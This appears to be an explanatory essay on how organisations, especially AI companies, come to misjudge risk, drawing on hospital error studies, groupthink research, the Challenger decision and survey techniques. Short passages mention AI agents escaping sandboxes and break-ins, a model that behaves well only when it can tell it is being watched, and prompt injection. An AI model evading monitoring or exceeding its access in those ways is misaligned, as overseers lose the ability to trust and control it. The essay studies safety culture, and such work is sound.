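Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* describes Edmondson's study of eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson also sent a survey about teamwork and leadership to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

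Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher error rates. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no match. The correlation between error rates and the quality of relationships in the unit was also 0.74.

The pattern remained after Edmondson allowed for how ill the patients were, and she concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report their mistakes. Separating the errors by how the investigators found them is one way to test this. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 among errors they knew about only because somebody volunteered them, but 0.31 among those that also showed up in the charts. With eight units, the lower figure could easily be chance. If the better-led teams had simply made more mistakes, the charts should have shown much the same pattern as the reports.

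A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error rates or the survey, spent time in each unit and ranked all eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that managers of the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while managers of the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

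Eight units is a very small sample, and the survey's direct measure of willingness to report correlated with the error rates at only 0.55, which wasn't statistically significant. Edmondson also accepted that she couldn't separate how many errors people made from how many they detected. Her data therefore can't show that the open units were safer, although she suspected they were.

A manager sees only the errors that people reveal. Suppose one unit makes 30 errors and reveals 80% of them, while another makes 50 and reveals 6%. The manager sees 24 errors in the first and 3 in the second, and may well send the first unit to learn from the second.

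The same applies to incidents at an AI company. If a team reports half as many incidents as before, it may have become safer or less willing to report, and the count alone can't show which. The company needs a second count that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to talk, like the charts the investigators had, and an automated search of the logs could provide it. If the search finds as many incidents as before while staff report half as many, staff have probably stopped reporting some of them. The company should compare the two counts team by team, because a good company-wide average could hide one team that doesn't report. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that openness was a feature of small work groups, typically of four to twenty people, and varied between units of the same hospital.

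### Do AI workers stay quiet?

A survey reported in October 2026 seemed to answer this question. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

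The question's wording makes the result weaker than the headline. It covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so someone who once failed to object to a flattering demo would count. A single occasion was enough, which a long career makes likely. Milliken and colleagues found a slightly higher figure, 85%, among consultants and bankers in the early 2000s. The two surveys used different questions and very different respondents, but the comparison gives no reason to think that AI workers are quieter than anyone else. Asking people how many of their last five safety concerns they had raised would be more informative.

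How the agency recruited respondents matters even more. Anyone using the 82% needs to know how many people answered, how the agency found them, and whether "AI workers" means researchers at frontier companies or anyone whose employer sells an AI product. If half of all AI workers had stayed silent at some point, and they were four and a half times as likely as the rest to fill in the survey, the result would still be 82%. A marketing agency also benefits from a number that people will repeat, and a finding that most workers speak up would have attracted less attention.

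The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has designed a more careful survey. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks what stops people from speaking up and how companies handle the concerns they raise. Every question is optional, including the one about which company a person works for. Coventry University's ethics board approved the design. To keep out impostors, AIWI controls where people can enter the survey and includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It plans to publish a report on the results.

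Anonymity makes this difficult, because the group has to check that respondents are genuine without learning who they are. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to spot suspicious answers. This may just be loose wording, but the nervous employees the survey most needs to reach are the most likely to notice it.

By 2025, the group had also spoken to current and former staff at frontier companies. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's whistleblowing procedure. Another expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using official channels, a fear similar to those in the 2003 interviews. Every insider the group spoke to supported its demand that companies publish their whistleblowing policies. The demand may be popular, but people who are happy with their company's procedures have less reason to talk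 to a whistleblowing organisation.

### Private chats, resignations and anonymous briefings

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 briefly showed outsiders what some staff had been saying in private. "It's what we've all been saying," one colleague wrote in a group chat, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public. In the report, a dozen employees of several companies described similar discussions in encrypted chats and at private dinners.

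These messages are good evidence of what the people in the chat believed, since they were writing to colleagues and not to the public. But people join a chat about AI safety because they worry about it, and they may hesitate to sound relaxed there, so "all" may mean only everyone in the chat.

People who resign publicly are an even less representative group. They are very worried, can afford to leave and care less about being welcome in the industry. Within days, others spoke publicly without leaving their jobs. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, Julie Steele of OpenAI said that companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he was worried that AI would kill everyone. Hubinger and Steele are safety researchers, so their colleagues expect them to worry. A product manager would probably face worse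 consequences for saying the same.

Connor Leahy, US director of the campaign group ControlAI, told the newspaper that people had long been scared of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme" but that there was now "a bit of a dam break". Leahy lobbies for AI regulation and has a stake in this account, but it fits both economic models, in which many people can start giving warnings at once without all of them having found new evidence. If Coxon's resignation made it more respectable to sound worried, each later speaker had less to lose. And if the Hugging Face break-in in July had raised the shared estimate of danger from 10% to 25%, an engineer with the same 80%-reliable sign would now put the danger at 57%, and answering "danger" would be better for her reputation.

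Two years earlier, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) had already described a report, commissioned by the US government, that found significant safety concerns among staff at leading companies.

Anonymous briefings let people speak without risking their reputation. In November 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models, and staff with direct knowledge feared executives would put profit first. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

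With more than two dozen sources, the story is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. But anonymous sources avoid the embarrassment of being wrong, so they may exaggerate more freely. Reporters also tend to hear from people who want something to change, and the number of sources doesn't show what share of the staff agrees with them.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. In these replies, neither company denied that its staff were worried or said how many were. The heads of both companies had called for a slower pace in September, so staff who later urged caution were partly agreeing with their bosses, which is much easier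 than contradicting them.

A much larger survey gives a calmer picture. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers and found that most focused on everyday problems with how people use AI. Malicious use, one of the most common concerns, came up in 10.6% of answers. Most of these researchers had probably never seen an unreleased frontier model, so their answers can't settle what insiders believe. But they are a reminder that the people who speak publicly don't represent everyone in the field.

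### The company's own good name

Executives can talk about the dangers of AI in general with little damage to their company's reputation, because the warning applies equally to its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world". A company finds it harder to admit that its own model recently did something dangerous. This may be one reason OpenAI left its staff's reasoning out of its account of the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's public risk report in August didn't show how close its estimate was to the threshold.

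Staff may protect their employer's reputation as well as their own. AIWI tries to remove this motive by telling people that it doesn't rank companies, so making their employer look good or bad won't help or hurt it. Journalists and investors do compare companies.

Comparing companies by the incidents they disclose can mislead in the same way as comparing hospital units. The number of incidents a company publishes depends on how many happen, what share it finds, and what share of those it makes public. Suppose one company has 40 incidents, finds 30 and publishes 24. A rival has 100, finds 20 and publishes 2. The published counts make the rival look safer, although it had two and a half times as many incidents.

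In theory, silence should look bad too. Suppose readers know that five companies have counted their incidents and that the totals are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, but not which total belongs to which company. If none of them publishes, readers will assume 30 for each. The company with 10 gains by publishing, and readers will then assume 35 for each of the other four. That gives the company with 20 a reason to publish, and the process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the company with 50 is silent.

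When readers can't tell whether a silent company has counted its safety incidents, they may assume it has none to report, so the company can protect its reputation by not looking. The first company to search its old records thoroughly then looks worse than rivals that never searched.

Companies can make the comparison fairer by publishing how many test runs they checked. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,006 runs. At that rate, a rival that checked only 500 runs would find none about 99% of the time, so its report of no break-ins would show very little.

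## How groups come to share a mistaken view of risk

An organisation can understate a risk even when everyone in it says what they believe. Before the financial crisis of 2008, managers who turned American mortgages into securities were well placed to see trouble coming. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, cites a study which found that these managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and were slower to sell when prices fell. If they had seen the trouble and kept quiet, they would presumably have been careful with their own money.

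What people do outside an interview can reveal more about their beliefs than what they say in it. If an engineer says that her company's AI agents are safe, and also lets one of them manage her bank account, she probably means it. She may still be wrong, and her colleagues may be wrong in the same way.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis offered the best-known explanation in the early 1970s, after studying foreign-policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that in some close-knit groups, the wish for unanimity overrides members' motivation to "realistically appraise alternative courses of action".

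Janis thought closeness among members was necessary for groupthink but not enough to cause it. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a favourite option, it has no settled way of weighing choices, and its members have similar backgrounds and opinions. Stress also makes it more likely, especially after a recent failure or when nobody expects to find a better plan than the leader's.

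Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves and put pressure on anyone who doesn't, so everybody seems to agree. Some act as "mindguards", shielding the group from unwelcome information. The group then considers too few options, ignores the risks of the one it prefers, consults few experts and makes no plan for failure.

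The list includes both concealment and sincere error. A private interview may bring out doubts that someone has kept from colleagues, but a person who feels invulnerable has no such doubts to reveal.

Most of the early support for Janis's theory of groupthink came from case studies of decisions whose results were already known. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) reviewed these along with the first laboratory tests. In one test, Matie Flowers gave student teams a school crisis to resolve. Teams whose leaders pressed for their own solution proposed fewer alternatives and used fewer of the facts, as Janis would expect. But teams of friends did no worse than teams of strangers, although closeness was supposed to be central to the theory.

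Another team looked for groupthink in the official report on the Challenger disaster and counted twice as many statements for it as against. They found none about how close-knit the decision makers were. They also had no comparison group, so they couldn't say whether a report on another bad decision would have given the same result.

Later tests also found little support for groupthink theory. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years, none of which confirmed the whole chain from conditions to symptoms to errors. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, reports that two were supported and seven had significant results in the opposite direction. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests,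 so it doesn't easily explain seven.

Defenders of the theory can reply that experiments on students don't reproduce the conditions presidential advisers face in a crisis. Janis meant the theory to apply to highly stressful decisions, and only where practically all the symptoms were present. But those conditions also exclude most of what people call groupthink. For example, a consultant who finds three of the symptoms in the minutes of a weekly safety meeting has not found groupthink in Janis's sense.

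The best-supported claim in groupthink theory is that a domineering leader narrows the discussion. The claim that close-knit groups are more prone to groupthink is poorly supported. Aldag cites a study in which members of close-knit groups censored themselves less and disagreed more, which fits Edmondson's finding that hospital units with better relationships reported more of their errors. A company worried about groupthink should probably try to stop executives from dominating discussions before it considers breaking up close-knit teams.

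### Facts that only one person knows

A group can reach the wrong conclusion without any pressure to agree. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose between three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two each had four of both. When every student read all the information about the candidates, 83% of 18 groups chose A.

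In the other groups, each student read about all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, with a different two for each student. Together, the members still had all the facts, and the instructions had warned them that their colleagues might know things they didn't. Only seven of these 38 groups (18%) chose A, the right answer, and all seven had started with at least two members who already favoured A. Discussion didn't help, and in one version the share of students who preferred candidate B rose from 61% beforehand to 75% afterwards.

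Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. If *k* people know a fact and each has a probability *p* of mentioning it, independently of the others, the chance that it comes up is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each member of a four-person group has an independent 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. Stasser and Titus add that people mostly bring up facts that support what they already prefer.

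At the invented AI company, everyone at the launch meeting knows that the new model passed its tests. Only the engineer knows that an agent stopped misbehaving as soon as somebody opened its log, and only the safety lead knows that one of the tests is out of date. Each weighs one worry against a lot of good news, so each may sincerely favour the launch. If they put the two facts together, they might suspect that the model behaves well only when it can tell someone is watching.

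In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies of groups in which some facts were known to everyone and others to only one member. Groups mentioned far more of the shared facts than of the unshared ones, a gap of about two standard deviations. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they were also eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. That is a large effect whether "eight times" refers to odds, as is common in such analyses, or to probabilities. If a fully informed group had an 80% chance of success, a group with scattered facts would have a 33% chance on the first reading and a 10% chance on the second.

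Sharing all the facts may not be enough to correct a mistaken view. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job applicants, then a record of a discussion that revealed all the facts. Hardly any of them identified the best applicant, because they judged the new facts according to their first preference. An executive who has already decided to launch may likewise see an engineer's observation as interesting but unimportant.

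How a group sees its task also affects whether it finds the right answer. In *Discovery of hidden profiles by decision making groups*, students discussed a murder mystery whose vital clues were split among them. Of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, 67% did so, compared with 35% of those that believed the evidence was insufficient and they would have to use their judgement. Companies usually treat whether a model is safe enough as a matter of judgement, which may discourage people from asking each other what they know.

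Groups seem more likely to find the right answer when their members disagree at the outset. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong option hardly ever discovered the right one. Groups that began divided did better, even when no member had initially preferred the right option. Stasser and Titus looked for the same benefit in their smaller, earlier study and did not find it.

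This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for groupthink, but it doesn't show how often organisations go wrong, because the researchers arranged the facts so that the ones everybody knew were misleading. In most real decisions, the widely known facts probably support the right choice. The danger is greatest when a risk is new, because its first signs tend to reach one person at a time.

### How denial can spread

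Groups sometimes ignore a warning that every member has seen. Bénabou's model shows how this could happen among reasonable people. They ignore bad news because accepting it would mean dreading the outcome until it arrives, and hoping is more pleasant. Nobody in the model has private information or copies anyone else's guess.

Suppose bad news arrives about a project. Each person can accept it and stop work, or explain it away and carry on. The following numbers are invented:

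- If everyone carries on, each person gains 10 if the project is sound and loses 10 if it isn't.
- A fifth of that gain or loss comes from the person's own decision to carry on, and four fifths from the decisions of colleagues.
- Carrying on costs a person 1 in effort.
- Looking forward to an outcome, or dreading it, matters a quarter as much as the outcome itself.
- Before the news, everyone thought there was an 80% chance that the project was sound.

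When the engineer's colleagues accept the bad news, her payoff is 0 if she accepts it too. If she alone explains it away, the effort lowers her payoff by 1, and she eventually loses another 2 through her own part in the project. Meanwhile she enjoys a hope worth 2.5, a quarter of the 10 she expects. She normally faces facts, so she trusts her own optimism completely. Her total is −0.5, so she is better off accepting the news.

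Now suppose her colleagues all explain the news away. If she accepts it and stops work, she still loses 8 through their decisions, and dreading that loss lowers her total by another 2, to −10. If she joins them, she spends 1 and eventually loses 10. She knows that people here, herself included, tend to forget bad news, so her optimism only takes her back to the original 80%. At that level she expects a gain of 6, and hoping for it is worth 1.5 to her. Her total is −9.5, so denial is now the better choice.

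The project is equally bad in both cases, but her colleagues' denial makes the truth more frightening. That gives her more reason to avoid it, and her denial does the same to them, so the group can settle into either pattern. Everyone gets 0 if they all face the facts and −9.5 if nobody does. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

Let *q* be the original chance that the project is sound, *H* its value to each person if it is, *L* its value if it isn't, and *a* the share that depends on a person's own decision. Both patterns are possible only if

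(1 − *q*)(*H* − *L*) < (1 − *a*)(−*L*).

The right-hand side is the damage that colleagues' denial does to each person. In the example, it is 8 and the left-hand side is 4. Hope must also matter to people between about 0.21 and 0.3 times as much as the outcome. Below that range they would always face the facts, and above it they never would.

In Bénabou's model, the reverse happens when colleagues' optimism does some good even if the news is bad. A team may learn that its new test is less useful than it hoped but still worth finishing to the company. If the others carry on cheerfully, a disappointed tester has less to dread and finds the news easier to accept, so denial limits its own spread. Bénabou describes this kind of shared optimism as good morale.

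Denial also tends to spread from managers to staff, because a manager's mistake can put workers out of a job while a worker's mistake does the manager little harm. These workers come to believe the manager's opinion, whereas Prendergast's "yes men" repeat it because they are rewarded for agreeing. The effect is strongest where people can't easily escape the consequences. At the energy company Enron, employees had on average 58% of their pension savings in its shares. They could have sold at almost any time before it collapsed, and most never did. Staff at AI companies often have a lot of money in company shares too. If they also think that an AI catastrophe would reach them wherever they worked, resigning offers no escape, which under the model gives them more reason to deny the risk.

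The evidence for the model is mostly indirect. In experiments, people who learned how they ranked for intelligence or looks adjusted their opinions of themselves less after bad news than after good. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had formally studied such self-serving beliefs across a whole company, so the model is an account of how denial could spread, without proof that it does. Researchers could test it by checking whether employees who could leave without losing much take the same warning more seriously than those who couldn't.

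### Challenger

People may also stop recognising a warning sign. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the boosters' joints. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

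Diane Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* traces the mistake back over several years. After earlier flights, engineers had found O-ring damage that the design did not allow for, and had openly recorded it. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged rings, the damage looked more acceptable. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how this reversed the burden of proof. Engineers originally had to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

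Feynman's appendix to the commission's report gives an example of the reasoning. On one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Nobody understood why they had, so nobody could be sure the erosion would stop at a third next time.

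The safe flights were also much weaker evidence than they seemed. Compare the extremes of the estimates that Feynman reported, about 1 in 100 from working engineers and 1 in 100,000 from managers. Challenger had been preceded by 24 successful shuttle flights. If the managers were right, a run like that was almost certain. If the engineers were right, its probability was

0.99²⁴ ≈ 79%.

Someone who initially thought the managers' and engineers' estimates equally likely should have given the managers' estimate only a 56% chance of being right after 24 flights without a loss. After the 25th flight was lost, the engineers' estimate was nearly 800 times as likely as the managers'. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

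Vaughan argued that managers sincerely believed the Challenger launch was safe, because over years of ordinary decisions they had come to see damaged O-rings as normal. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. Feynman was less sure what the managers believed. Groupthink doesn't explain the decision very well, because the engineers objected clearly and the managers heard them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, conclude that letting people dissent is not enough if their dissent cannot affect the decision.

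A group can also come to share a mistaken view of risk by changing the assumptions in a model. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The department responded by changing assumptions in its model, which made the risk look acceptable without anyone having to hide it. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and customers rushed to withdraw their money.

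### Getting away with it

The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in 2008 that near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, often make people less careful. In one experiment, NASA staff, aerospace contractors and business students judged a fictional manager who had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw because time was short. Some read that the spacecraft worked, some that the flaw caused a problem but the craft survived by luck, and some that the craft was lost. People rated the manager about as highly when the craft survived by luck as when it had no problem, although the manager had made the same bad decisions in both cases.

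In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on, although everyone had the same estimate of the chance of damage. They found the same odds less worrying, more than they thought damage was less likely.

A few safe outcomes can justify lowering a risk estimate slightly, as with the shuttle flights. But the rover's drivers already knew the odds, so earlier luck gave them no good reason to take the risk.

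How a near miss is described can change how people respond to it. In later experiments about hurricanes, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people became more careful when the account stressed how close the damage had come. At an AI company, "agent left its sandbox, no harm done" and "agent was one password away from customer records when a monitor stopped it" might describe the same incident. A team that reads fifty reports of the first kind may come to see escapes as routine. Something similar may have happened to the OpenAI staff who let an evaluation continue in June 2026.

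### Are AI companies drifting?

Several writers have applied Vaughan's idea to AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Rehberger argues that companies let AI systems take important actions with less and less human checking because "it worked last time", and so mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. A company could test this claim fairly easily by counting how many kinds of action needed a person's approval a year ago and how many still do.

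Barkett and colleagues make a broader argument. They compare AI companies with the organisations behind three disasters: Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. They find the same four mechanisms in all of these cases and in AI:

- Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. AI companies are racing each other, and governments have joined in.
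- People treat past success as proof of safety. A model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes the next release easier to approve.
- The division of labour keeps information from those who could act on it. Operators at Three Mile Island had got used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them, and safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a launch.
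- Outside oversight weakens. Boeing's own employees did much of the regulator's checking, and AI companies largely write and enforce their own safety frameworks.

On this view, a company could complete every step in its safety framework and still drift towards accepting more risk, because the steps would gradually become less strict. Barkett and colleagues therefore think existing safety teams and evaluations offer less protection than they appear to.

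The weakness is the choice of cases. Suppose 1,000 organisations have all four mechanisms and ten of them have a disaster. Anyone who studies three of those ten will find all four mechanisms in each, although 99% of the organisations with those mechanisms had no disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They chose these three because disasters produce thorough investigations, while organisations that haven't failed rarely open their records.

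They also cite a review of 33 studies that found this kind of drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which they take as a sign that drift is general. But if drift occurs in every industry, most organisations with it must get through most years without a catastrophe, so finding it at an AI company is weak evidence of how close that company is to one. A better study would compare organisations that failed with similar ones that didn't, to see whether drift was more common or more severe in those that failed.

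The evidence from inside AI companies is also thin. Barkett and colleagues say that the burden of proof has already shifted at these companies, as it did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2014 to 2018 and discuss AI races in general, so they can't show how OpenAI or Anthropic approves a launch today. Some recent evidence points the other way. OpenAI's new rule that responders should normally pause an activity after the most severe alerts puts the burden of proof back on those who want to continue, at least on paper.

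AI companies differ from NASA in other ways. They employ many people whose job is to worry about disaster, and some of them publish a lot about the dangers. But an engineer could measure the damage to an O-ring, whereas it may be hard to tell whether an odd remark from an AI model is a warning at all. Barkett and colleagues concede that the departures of safety researchers and the changes to companies' frameworks fit their theory but could also mean that companies are learning under difficult conditions.

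One proposed test of whether companies are learning or drifting is to look at what prompts changes to their frameworks. The changes should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, and should follow competitors' moves and make the rules more permissive if they are drifting. This is a good idea, though a rival's new model can be both a competitive threat and a source of information about what AI can do. Anthropic's August 2026 change to its threshold for automated AI research would be a natural case to examine. A researcher would need to know who proposed the change, what evidence they had, and whether the old threshold would have produced a different result.

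Kroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of disasters, also selected because things went wrong, but they include a success. Large internet companies keep complicated services running reliably partly because managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept. If a service exceeds that limit, the company can delay new features until it is reliable again. Managers can usually override the limit, but this is deliberately made difficult. This suggests that technology companies can hold to a standard under commercial pressure, at least when a failure quickly costs them money. They have less reason to do so when a risk hasn't yet caused a loss.

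### Sharing too much fear

A group can also overestimate risk. If everyone at a company has heard about the same few frightening incidents, but only the people who investigated them know the reassuring details, those details are less likely to come up in discussion and the group will be too worried. Discussion also tends to push a group further in the direction its members already lean, because they hear new arguments for what they already think. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions*, which combined 126 results from 33 articles, found that groups shift towards risk on average, but a team of people who joined a company because they feared AI may well shift towards caution.

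Some critics think a whole field has come to share a mistaken view of risk. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, and quote a study's claim that the community worried about existential risk has "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". Even if the community has settled on too few solutions, the danger could still be real. McLean's interviews also suggest that the field is less uniform than this claim implies.

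OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 eased once the company saw no strong evidence of misuse. But a company that never releases a model may never find out whether the danger was real. A cautious group's fear can therefore last as long as an incautious group's confidence, because neither group sees much evidence against its belief.

A group can be very afraid of a risk and still take few precautions. An earlier version of Bénabou's paper describes the opposite of shared denial, in which a group becomes fatalistic. Employees who are convinced that someone will build a catastrophic AI whatever they do may see little point in delaying their own launch by a month. They may also be so used to thinking about the end of the world that an agent escaping its sandbox seems minor. An interviewer who asked them only how worried they were about AI would conclude that the company was very cautious. Asking what they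 did the last time an agent escaped would be a better way to learn whether they are cautious about their own work.

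## Ways of asking and checking that reduce distortion

Anonymity helps when people are withholding concerns, but not when they have accepted a danger or never noticed it. If, as Vaughan argued, NASA's managers sincerely believed the Challenger launch was safe, an anonymous survey probably would not have stopped it.

An interviewer can often tell why staff understate a risk by comparing their answers with each other and with the facts. If staff call the incident backlog serious in private and manageable in meetings, they are holding back. If they believe 50 incidents are open when the true number is 500, they haven't seen the problem. If they know it is 500 and think that is normal, they have come to accept it.

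### Adding noise to protect the respondent

Suppose a company asks its staff, "Do you know of a safety problem here that nobody has recorded?" Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, lets them answer truthfully without revealing that they know of one. In a common version, each person tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly.

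If *p* is the share of people who really know of a problem, the share who say "yes" is

½ + ½*p*.

If 62% say "yes", then *p* = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 24%. A manager who found out that a particular engineer had said "yes" would learn little, because only 24 of every 62 people who gave that answer know of a problem.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 200 respondents, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, compared with 6 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The company would need about five times as many people to get the same precision. In a team of eight, the method is useless. Five "yes" answers would suggest that 25% of the team know of a problem, but the coins alone would produce five or more heads 36% of the time. Three "yes" answers would give an impossible estimate of −25%.

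People with nothing to report may also be unwilling to say "yes" just because they tossed heads. If a quarter of those who toss heads say "no" instead, a true rate of 24% will show up as −1%. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments, which found that the method could give lower and less accurate estimates than simply asking, and sometimes negative ones. Respondents worried that an innocent answer would look like a confession. The problem did not occur when the behaviour was something to be proud of. In another online experiment, with 6,505 people, researchers could compare what participants said about cheating in dice games with whether they had cheated. The version in which chance forces some people to say "yes" did not reduce misreporting.

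A computer can add the noise instead, which is called garbling. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested this in a phone survey of 2,245 workers at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. They asked about harassment by the workers' direct supervisors. For some workers, chosen at random, the survey recorded about two in every ten answers as complaints regardless of what the person said. A supervisor who saw a leaked complaint couldn't be sure that the worker had made it. The true share of complaints is then

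(recorded share − 0.2) / 0.8.

| Behaviour by supervisor | Reported when asked directly | Increase due to garbling | Estimate from all groups with garbling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | 7.7% |

The last column doesn't exactly match the increases because it pools groups that also differed in other ways. In some, the interviewer chatted with workers first to build trust, and in some, the survey didn't ask which team they were on. Neither change had a significant effect by itself.

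Among teams with at least one worker who had been sexually harassed, only 8% had a second victim, so a firm that waited for two complaints before acting would miss most cases. An AI company that investigates a safety concern only when two people raise it could make the same mistake.

These results are impressive, but they come from one firm, and nobody knows the true rates of harassment. Boudreau and colleagues assumed that nobody made a false complaint, which seems reasonable for harassment in that setting but less reasonable when an employee might want to delay a launch. Workers also have to trust that the software does what the interviewer says, so an outside organisation should run it. Small teams are still a problem, because if staff know that exactly two answers in a team of ten are automatically recorded as complaints, a leaked list with three complaints proves that somebody complained.

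Garbled complaints are too uncertain to justify punishing anyone. At the rates in this study, fewer than a third of recorded sexual harassment complaints would be real. This uncertainty matters less for safety incidents, because a company can respond to a complaint by searching its logs without punishing anyone.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004, for questions where nobody can check the answer. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Let *x̄*ₖ be the share who actually give answer *k*, and *ȳ*ₖ the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted. Someone who gives answer *k* and predicts shares *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on scores

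ln(*x̄*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *x̄*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x̄*ⱼ).

The part before the plus sign rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The rest penalises inaccurate predictions, and the positive number α sets how large the penalty is.

Suppose everyone predicts that 20% of respondents will say they know of an unrecorded safety problem, but 30% say so. Each "yes" scores ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41 and each "no" scores ln(0.7/0.8) ≈ −0.13. With α = 1, everyone also loses about 0.03 for predicting 20% instead of 30%.

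The scheme works because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. An engineer who has seen an unrecorded problem usually thinks such problems are more common than her colleagues do. She therefore expects the group to underestimate the number of "yes" answers, which makes "yes" her best answer. A colleague who has seen no such problem reasons the other way and answers "no".

In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the scheme to ask academic psychologists about ten questionable research practices. Of the 5,964 psychologists they emailed, 2,155 responded. The survey was anonymous, so instead of paying respondents, the team donated to a charity each respondent chose. It told one group that more truthful answers would mean a larger donation, and told a control group only that it would donate.

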